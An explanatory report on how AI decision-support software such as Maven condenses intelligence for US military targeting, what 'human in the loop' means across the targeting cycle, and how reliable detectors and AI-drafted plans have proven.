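# Human Decisions on Military Strikes and the AI That Informs Them

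## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop for a strike?

In military usage, a human in the loop is a person who must approve a strike before it happens. The phrase has become common because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to prepare strikes. Software sorts satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications, then proposes targets and drafts plans of attack for a person to approve or reject. Specialists use the term AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) for software that uses AI to gather, combine and interpret data and to offer information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.

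The US military has used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that a data platform and the Maven Smart System had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. Maven is the military's most widely used AI-DSS for targeting. Officials answer worries about such numbers by saying that people still make the decisions. How well that answers those worries depends on how a strike comes about, because the final approval is one step among many.

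### One planned air strike

US forces prepare strikes through the targeting cycle, a repeated process of setting aims, finding and vetting targets, choosing weapons, striking and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases. Suppose an enemy army is advancing and the joint force commander, who directs the units of all the services in the campaign, wants to starve it of fuel. The commander first issues guidance on what the strikes should achieve, which kinds of target come first, and who may approve them.

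Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, from wells and refineries to pipelines and storage tanks. They estimate how much the system depends on each site and how easily an attack could disrupt that site, taking into account reserves and repair times. If they choose a depot, they open an electronic folder to hold intelligence, planning and legal information about it. A board or similar body later validates the target by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force). A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools.

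In another check, called vetting, national intelligence agencies examine whether a target is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against doing it for every target, because that would overwhelm the agencies. They intend it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or that may also have a civilian use.

Targeting officers pick the exact points to hit at the depot, work out how many bombs of which type are needed, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. The Joint Chiefs do not allow that estimate alone to decide whether to strike. If the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the region, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president. A military lawyer, whom US forces call a judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the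 decision.

The commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritized list on which the depot is one entry. By then, targeting staff have condensed each folder into a brief, and planners normally present the commander with a summary of the plan. So even before AI was involved, commanders made decisions from summaries written by other people.

After approval, the air headquarters issues an air tasking order, which assigns missions for a 24-hour period. According to the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours developing each order, and about five orders are at different stages at any time. The unit that will fly the mission checks the coordinates, impact angles and fuze settings. For planned missions, the air commander passes the authority to attack to the weapon crew, who must still follow the rules of engagement. After the attack, analysts assess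 the damage and may recommend another.

The analysts, the validation board, the commander and the crew could each have stopped the strike on the depot, so "a human in the loop" could describe any of them.

Both manuals have since changed. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new joint version that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. The Air Force reissued its own manual on May 1. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm among the changes, but the six-stage air tasking cycle remains.

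### Planned and late-appearing targets

The depot is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes in advance on known targets. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or gain priority, too late for that planning. When a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel at noon, staff cannot take three days to write the order to strike it. The distinction depends on the time available for planning and has little to do with whether the target moves. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile target, and a strike on a building can become urgent when an enemy leader walks into it.

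The U.S. Air Force handles dynamic targets in six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects a target such as a launcher, and operators confirm its identity and position and keep it in view. Staff then choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage and obtain approval. All of this may have to happen within minutes, so commanders often run steps in parallel and delegate approval, for example to the head of the operations floor. If an armed drone detects the target, finding and fixing can become nearly a single step.

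The same legal standards apply as for the depot. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about such a target when they strike it. Faster software has the most obvious appeal for these targets, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one product built for that purpose.

### Levels of decision

Armed forces also sort decisions by scope. Political leaders and the most senior commanders make strategic decisions, which concern the aims of a war, such as whether to attack a country's oil industry at all. Operational decisions turn those aims into a campaign, as when the joint force commander ranks fuel targets above bridges on the target list. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, as when a pilot over a fuel depot sees a civilian convoy at the gate and decides not to release the bomb.

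A tactical mistake can have strategic results. According to FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, a 2016 Pentagon manual warned that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The rule that refers some targets to the defense secretary or the president addresses this danger, but only if someone at a lower level recognizes the target as sensitive.

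The term "strategic strike" is also ambiguous. It can mean any strike with consequences for the whole war, such as killing a head of state with one ordinary bomb, or, more narrowly, an attack with nuclear or other long-range weapons. A promise that humans will decide on strategic strikes therefore applies to very different sets of strikes depending on which meaning is intended.

### In, on and out of the loop

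With a human in the loop, the system does not strike until a person approves. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody supervises the individual attack. The practical difference between "in" and "on" is that if the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio fails or because they are looking at another screen, the strike goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

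Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can recognize and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, is an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. It can reportedly choose and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut its radio link. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, before modern AI.

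An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US definition, which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces, includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems. Engineering alone does not determine the category, because a force can own a weapon that can attack by itself and still require a person's consent to each attack, as the Altius shows.

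### When advice comes close to a decision

An AI-DSS seems different in kind, because it produces information that a person must act on before a strike happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this in *AI Decision Support Systems* with software that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan using only aircraft already nearby, but the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The targeting officer, the commander and the lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

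People do real work in that story. In a version where they do much less, an AI-DSS shows an officer forty buildings, each with a label such as "command post" and a confidence score. The officer reads each entry for eight seconds and presses "approve," and the coordinates go to an aircraft overhead. Formally this is still decision support with a human in the loop, since no strike happens without the officer's approval. But the officer has seen only the software's output, and so has no independent way to tell whether a label is wrong. If the officer approves all forty, the aircraft hits the same buildings it would have hit if the software had sent it the coordinates directly.

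It is unclear who selected the targets in this case. The officer had some part in it, since he or she could have refused any of them, and an autonomous weapon offers no such chance. But the software picked the forty buildings out of a city. The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the targets, so it is of little help when a person's part in the selection is reduced to pressing a button. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover AI-DSS at all.

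Eight seconds may be enough for a last look at a target if, over the previous three days, analysts have built a folder on it and a board has validated it. The same look is a much weaker safeguard when nobody has examined the target before, and AI can reduce the number of people who examine targets. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This saves a lot of labor, but it also leaves far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

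The campaign in Iran shows how fast the US military can strike. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reported. That averages one target every 86 seconds. In a sworn declaration, Stanley described 2,000 munitions used on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work at once and US commands prepare databases of targets before a war. Still, critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

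### The principle as officials state it

Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave the best-known statement of the official position. In a video of March 11, 2026, less than two weeks into the war, he said that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and credited AI tools with helping leaders decide faster. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, including what not to shoot and when. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not identify the systems.

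Others in the administration have taken the same position. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions," and Vice President J.D. Vance said that military personnel must keep the final say on AI-assisted targeting, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official promised a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions." That wording is looser than Cooper's, which covers every choice to shoot, because it leaves room to argue about which decisions are critical.

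But Cooper's statement covers only the last decision, not who or what chose the information the decider sees. It would be true of a commander who chose freely among ten targets on a screen without learning that the software had left the clinic next door out of its summary of the third target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that an AI-DSS structures the choice before the human arrives at it. A commander's staff has always done this too, as with the summary of the fuel depot, but the commander could ask the analyst why the depot was on the list and what had been left off. Getting a comparable answer from software requires a usable record of where each piece of information came from, and someone with the time to read it.

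## How does AI reduce the information a commander must handle?

Armed forces collect far more video, intercepted signals and written reports than their staffs can review. In 2009, US Air Force drones recorded about 24 years' worth of video over Afghanistan and Iraq, nearly three times as much as in 2007 (Drew, *Military Is Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, 2010). By early 2011, Air Force analysts were reviewing 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted signals every day (Shanker and Richtel, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, 2011). Watching 1,000 hours of video once at normal speed takes more than 80 people working twelve-hour shifts.

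Those people also have other things to do. Shanker and Richtel describe a 25-year-old lieutenant in Virginia who watched ten overhead screens while following up to 30 chats, talking on the phone and listening to the pilot of a spy plane. Extra information can make a person in that position notice less. When Army researchers had soldiers operate a tank while monitoring video from elsewhere, the soldiers often failed to see targets right around them.

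### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a dozen US special forces soldiers were near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, when American aircrews spotted vehicles moving a few miles away. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew sat in Nevada, and video analysts in Florida, whom the Air Force calls screeners, watched the same footage. Shortly before 9 a.m. the soldiers' commander, who could not see the vehicles himself, called in a helicopter attack. The three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The US counted 15 or 16 men killed, while village elders counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*.

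Air Force and Army officials later blamed information overload. They told Shanker and Richtel that the drone crew had solid reports of children but did not focus on those reports while handling video feeds and dozens of message and radio exchanges. One senior officer, who spoke anonymously, said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

The official findings name other causes. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and that poorly functioning command posts had failed to analyze the situation. He wrote that the crew "deprived the ground commander of vital information," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The summary in U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*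 (2010) does not mention overload. The US Air Force (2010) separately listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

The record of that morning fits McHale's account better than the overload story. The crew read the reports of children and disputed them, rather than losing them among other messages. When the screeners reported a child near one of the vehicles, the pilot complained that they were quicker to report kids than rifles. When the screeners then reported two children, he told the soldiers by radio about two "possible" children. At 7:10 a screener wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking," meaning they were in no position to attack the Americans from the side. The crew never passed that on, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that works through the investigation file.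 So the commander's view of the convoy came largely from a short spoken summary, which left out an expert opinion that the vehicles were leaving.

Staff elsewhere had useful information too. At a command post in Kandahar, a military lawyer watching the video saw no sign of hostile intent, and the staff decided to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The commander at Khod did not know this. To reach him, the staff had to send a chat message to the drone crew, who would radio the soldiers, who would then switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, a colonel at another base pressed for a strike because he thought the convoy was getting closer. Geographical Imaginations recounts that, by one investigator's figures, the distance had grown from about 5.5 kilometers to 15.

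A shared screen could have solved part of this problem. If everyone had seen the distance between the convoy and the soldiers on one map, the colonel's mistake would have been unlikely, and the screeners could have reached the commander without going through the crew. But the screen would not have made the crew believe the screeners. And a program that condensed the night's messages would still have had to weigh a doubtful sighting of a child against a doubtful sighting of a rifle, the judgment the pilot got wrong.

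### From sensor to screen

An AI-DSS condenses information in steps, using different kinds of software for different steps. In an invented example, an army corps collects 200,000 items overnight: stills from drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports. Of these, 143 show or mention the same missile-launcher truck, parked under trees beside a farm.

| Step | Main technique | What remains in all | What remains of the launcher |
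| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingest the feeds | Data conversion | 200,000 items | 140 video stills, 1 satellite image, 1 intercept, 1 patrol report |
| Detect objects | Computer vision for images, language models for text | 12,000 detections and reports | 90 stills, the satellite image, the intercept, the report |
| Match reports | Statistical tracking | 900 separate objects | One object, "probable launcher" |
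| Rank | Scoring rules or machine learning | 60 candidates | Fourth on the list |
| Check | Human analysts | 25 targets | Confirmed |
| Pair with weapons | Optimization | 25 targets with options | Two possible aircraft |
| Draft plans and summary | Language models | 8 targets that need the commander's own approval | A four-line entry |

During ingestion, the software converts every feed into a common format without removing anything, and records the time, place and sensor each item came from. This record, called the provenance, later lets an analyst trace an entry on the screen back to a particular photograph. By 2024, US Central Command had connected 179 data sources to Maven.

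Computer vision makes the first large cut in the information. Developers train a neural network on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around trucks, launchers and ships. Maven's training set contains at least four million labelled images. The network then draws its own boxes on new images, giving each a label and a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards every box that scores below a threshold the operators choose. A lower threshold keeps more real launchers, but also more tractors mistaken for them. In the example, branches hide the truck in 50 of the 140 stills, which does no harm because 90 others remain. But a launcher that appeared in only one still could be lost at this stage, and nobody later in the process would know it had been there. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do a similar job for text by picking out the object, place and time in a patrol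 report and putting them into the same format as the detections.

The software then has to work out that 93 sightings are one truck. The usual methods are statistical and older than the current wave of AI. In a simple version, the software divides the distance between two reports by their combined margin of error. Suppose the drone locates the truck to within 30 meters and the intercept locates a radio to within 400. The combined error is the square root of 30² + 400², or about 401 meters. If the reports are 300 meters apart, that is about three quarters of the combined error, and they could easily be of the same vehicle. If they are two kilometers apart, that is about five times the combined error, and the software keeps them separate. If the vehicle is moving, the software first estimates its current position.

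Matching also adds confidence, since a photograph and an intercept that agree are stronger evidence than either alone, but only if the sources are independent. If the patrol wrote its report after seeing the drone video, the software has counted one observation twice, and only good records of where the information came from would reveal the error.

The software ranks the remaining objects by scoring each against the commander's priorities. It might multiply a weight for the type of target by the confidence that the label is right. A launcher with a weight of 10 and a confidence of 0.8 scores 8, while a fuel truck with a weight of 3 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 2.85. The software can also remove anything on the no-strike list. Whoever sets the weights is judging what matters in the campaign, and that judgment influences every list the software then produces.

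In this example, analysts first look at pictures when 60 candidates remain, but forces can involve people earlier. Maven highlights images for intelligence analysts to review and then carries a strike request through the chain of command, as Probasco describes in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

Pairing targets with weapons is an optimization problem. Suppose jet A could reach the launcher in 10 minutes or a fuel depot in 12, while jet B, farther away, would need 15 minutes for the launcher and 40 for the depot. A planner who deals with the most urgent target first sends jet A to the launcher, leaving jet B with a 40-minute flight to the depot. Swapping them gets jet A to the depot in 12 minutes and jet B to the launcher in 15, which lowers the total flight time from 50 minutes to 27. The software gives every possible pairing of an aircraft *i* and a target *j* a score *c(i,j)*, here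 the flight time, and chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total, on the condition that every target gets one aircraft and no aircraft gets two targets. Ten jets and ten targets can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, too many for a person to compare but easy for a computer.

The best answer depends on which drawbacks the staff count. The swap delays the attack on the launcher by five minutes, and if the crew is about to drive away, that delay matters more than the depot. Choosing the right bomb is also harder than choosing the aircraft. In *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) consider software well suited to scheduling aircraft but unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably without experienced people.

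At the end of the process, a language model can again be used, this time to draft several courses of action (the alternative plans a staff puts before a commander) from the target list, the pairings and the commander's guidance, and to summarize the evidence for each. One plan might be to strike the launcher at once, and another to follow it for an hour to see whether it leads to others. The commander sees eight entries of a few lines each, which mention the farm beside the launcher only if the model kept it in the summary.

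Opinions differ on how much of this work to give to language models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favor narrow jobs that leave the model less room to invent things, such as removing secret details from a document before sharing it with an ally. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran much of Maven, had larger plans. In September 2025 its director said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence.

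### What the software does besides condensing

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-DSS by six functions, most of which concern what happens to information after the software condenses it. The software must *ingest* data of many kinds and keep a connected, current body of knowledge. It must use this knowledge to *generate* information suited to each user, so that an artillery officer at corps headquarters sees likely threats and the units best placed to engage them, while a supply planner sees which of those units will soon run out of shells. It must *enable* users to build their own displays and reports. It must also *automate* steps that follow a decision, *share* its knowledge with other authorized users, and *interface* with existing military systems so that nobody has to retype data from one system into another.

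In the launcher example, ingesting covers the steps that leave 900 separate objects, and generating covers the ranking, pairing and drafting. Sharing was missing at Uruzgan, where the screeners could not write to the soldiers on the ground. Maven limits sharing because it tailors its display to each user's role and security clearance, so two officers discussing the same target may see different information without realizing it.

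In automating and interfacing, the system does more than advise. Once a person approves an artillery strike, Maven transfers the target information and the firing order to the right units. It can connect directly to the system the Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery. This removes typing errors, which can be fatal in a set of coordinates. It also removes some of the people who used to handle the order between approval and firing and might have asked a question about it.

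### Maven, from drone video to every command

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Maven, a small team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to apply machine learning to military intelligence, beginning with the video that analysts had no time to watch. By December people had labelled 150,000 images to train the first detectors. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and later became the main supplier of the user interface.

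Cukor wanted to bring intelligence closer to operations. He found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice and was then under Kurilla's command. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop what became the Maven Smart System. Brigadier General John Cogbill, later the corps's deputy commander, told MeriTalk (2024) that the original idea was to take in data, use AI to identify potential targets, and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire.

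The first test, in August 2020, did not go very well, and soldiers doubted that AI was useful for artillery. The corps then worked with at least 21 companies in 90-day rounds. Engineers from some of the companies sat with soldiers during exercises, heard their complaints, changed the software and tried it again. Soldiers noticed that the detection algorithms got worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. They could do this because they used the system constantly and had a sense of what it should find.

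By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to the NGA's director, and every US combatant command had licenses by early 2026. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a worldwide task. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025, and NATO bought its own version that spring. But Cogbill, who had used it, gave Maven a "C," according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

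Ukraine's Delta, which has a similar purpose, is a shared digital map on which Ukrainian units can see enemy positions reported by drones, satellites and people on the ground. Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers developed it while their country was at war, whereas the US Army relied at first on exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Maven and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as software that draws on many sources to support decisions, usually about targets, but they note substantial differences between these systems.

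### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim for Maven comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the US cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

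This compares the staff needed for a given amount of work. Probasco does not report how often either cell misidentified targets, so the numbers do not show whether 20 people with Maven picked targets as accurately as 2,000 without it. Kurilla also judged the project by how efficient it made targeting.

The comparison also calls for caution because the cell in 2003 worked in a real invasion, while the corps developed and tested Maven largely in exercises, which ran from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. The two figures may also not count the same things. Probasco's wording suggests that 20 is the number of people in the cell itself, while 2,000 may include staff who supported it from outside. The smaller figure presumably leaves out the engineers who built and maintained the software. Even if the true ratio were 10 to 1, the reduction in staff would still be very large, and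 the US military has found the system useful enough to adopt it widely.

Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious tractor, but for a building with people in it, 72 seconds leaves time to read a summary and very little time to open the images it is based on.

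### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The corps's results concern artillery and missiles on land. Air strikes take longer to plan because staff must coordinate aircraft, crews, bombs, refueling tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. A shortage of any of these can force the staff to start again. This is why the air tasking order takes about three days to prepare, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War.

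Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle to see where a proposed AI-DSS could save time. They found some Air Force AI tools for parts of the job, but none that manages the whole cycle.

| Stage | Hours before the day of flying begins | What AI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The proposal leaves this stage out |
| Develop and nominate targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current database in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
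| Choose weapons and allocate aircraft | 48 to 18 | Collect the data for choosing weapons, and schedule the aircraft |
| Write and send the order | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents for staff to review |
| Fly the missions | The 24-hour day itself | The proposal leaves this stage out |
| Assess the results | During and after the missions | Maven already helps, and language models could speed it up |

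The clearest gain is in allocating aircraft. This work now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, much as delivery companies plan their routes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that staff could review and correct it within a few hours. Writing the order would take only as long as checking it. The three stages that AI could speed up add up to 60 hours, but they overlap, so together they take 48. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not say how short the whole cycle could become.

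Faster scheduling would also make it easier to change the plan. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the missions begin, because adding a target later means taking an aircraft from another mission. That mission then needs a replacement aircraft, which may need a different tanker. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the paper's authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets already on file. Dynamic targeting could not handle that many, because only a few aircraft stand by for urgent strikes. With an AI-DSS, planners could request a new schedule and see what each change would displace.

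Some of the benefit comes from consistency rather than speed. Staff now build the target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint, and different headquarters often hold different copies. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single database would make this mistake much less likely, but a wrong entry in it would affect every headquarters.

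Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the main obstacle is getting data about the military's own forces. In one example, a target requires four cruise missiles, and the software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two jets that can carry two missiles each. But the squadron's own files may be the only record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so someone has to call and ask. Until units supply such details continuously, a schedule that looks complete may assign missions that the crews cannot fly.

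If the cycle does get shorter, commanders can use the time they gain to strike sooner or to examine each target for longer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry about the pressure to act quickly. They warn that software that moves and summarizes information well may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments need.

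## How reliable is the condensed picture?

In the launcher example, the software condenses 143 pictures and reports into four lines about a truck beside a farm for the commander to read. Every word of those lines could be correct, and they could still mislead if the software left out something that would have changed the commander's mind.

Uncertainty is easily lost as information is condensed. The detector gave the truck a score of 0.8, the matching software turned that into "probable launcher," and a language model shortening the entry may leave out "probable." The score means that 80 of 100 boxes with that score contain launchers only if developers have compared the network's scores with what was actually there in pictures of similar terrain.

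Condensing can also hide disagreement. If the patrol had written that the truck was carrying irrigation pipes, software that goes by the number of sightings would discount its report as an outlier beside 90 video stills labelled "launcher." But the stills come from one drone filming one truck, so if the detector mistakes pipes for a launcher in one still, it will probably do the same in most of the others. The patrol's report could be better evidence than all 90 stills together. At Uruzgan, people did the condensing, and there too the commander never heard the screeners' dissenting view.

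An entry the software updated at 6 a.m. may depend on a satellite image from the previous afternoon, when nobody was working on the farm. If the entry no longer includes the source and time of its evidence, old and new evidence look the same on the map.

Omitted options are the hardest loss to notice. The language model that drafted two plans for the launcher might have left out a third, such as sending the patrol back for a closer look, and nothing on the screen would show that it was missing. A plan's wording can also affect its appeal. One described as having "a 90 percent chance of no civilian deaths" may appeal more than one described as having "a 10 percent chance of killing civilians," though the odds are identical. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways an AI-DSS may undermine careful judgment.

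Wood and colleagues also argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so people debating military AI should name the system they mean. A detector that mistakes tractors for launchers has a different fault from a language model that omits a caveat, so testing the reliability of one reveals little about the reliability of the other.

### Why most of a good detector's flags can be wrong

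Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the targets and 95 percent of the other objects. It flags 95 targets and misses five. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16 percent, are correct.

The result follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the detector flags, and *f* the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flag is correct is

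*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. The low figure comes mostly from *p*, the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, as they might be near an armored column, the same detector would produce 950 correct flags and 450 false ones, and 68 percent would be correct. In a test set where half the pictures show targets, 95 percent would be. So a developer can report an excellent test result for software that mostly raises false alarms over farmland.

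A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose a radar, also right 95 percent of the time, checks the 590 flagged objects, and the software keeps only those that both sensors flag.

| Stage | Targets | Other objects | Share that are targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any sensor | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the camera | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Flagged by both sensors | About 90 | About 25 | 78% |

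Requiring two sensors to agree makes the software miss about ten targets rather than five. Even then, more than one in five of the objects it flags is not a target.

Independent checks are hard to get. A metal decoy in the shape of a launcher may fool both the camera and the radar. If half of the camera's 495 false flags had a cause that also fooled the radar, about 260 of them would pass the second check, and only about a quarter of all remaining flags would be correct. An analyst who looks at the picture is also a second check, but a less independent one if the software has already drawn a box around the truck and labeled it "launcher".

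### What Maven's detectors have scored

Public figures on the accuracy of Maven's image recognition are scattered and mostly old. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the team first deployed its algorithms in Somalia at the end of 2017, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found some use for them. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of the detections were wrong.

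Yet Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that a week into combat trials the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. The two figures may describe different sites or dates. Both could also be true of the same software, since a detector can find 80 percent of the vehicles in a scene even if most of the objects it marks as vehicles are something else. An "accuracy" figure alone doesn't show which of these rates the testers measured.

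Terrain made a large difference. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In tests published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, Manson recalls in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, and it then began to find things. *The world this wiki*, a personal digest and so a weak source, puts Maven's false detections in Ukraine at about ten per square kilometer long after the retraining.

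These numbers are old, and today's detectors are probably much better. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a US think tank that promotes AI in national security, argues that computer vision is now mature and that military institutions lag behind. If so, the old percentages are a poor guide to the software in use over Iran. But the retraining in Ukraine points to a problem that general progress may not remove. Detection is hardest in the first days of a war in a new place, against equipment that the enemy has painted, covered or damaged, and that is also when commanders most want targets.

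*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed account that the Washington think tank CSIS published during the Iran war, gives no error rate for the current detectors. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says she wants the military to release "concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable or not reliable."

### The Air Force's planning experiments

More is publicly known about software that drafts plans. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks building tools alongside air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers work through simulated problems with and without the software, and evaluators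 compare the results. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to humans' |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; humans made 3 in about 16 minutes | Error rate similar to humans'; about 70% of one tool's answers valid |
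| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Under a minute; humans took about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool; 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match forces to them, draft plans | One team did five or six tasks in the time of one | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Plan with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | Not given | Not given |

In the first experiment, the same battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the unaided run came first, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. A group that did both rounds without the software would have shown how much practice helped, but Henley doesn't mention one.

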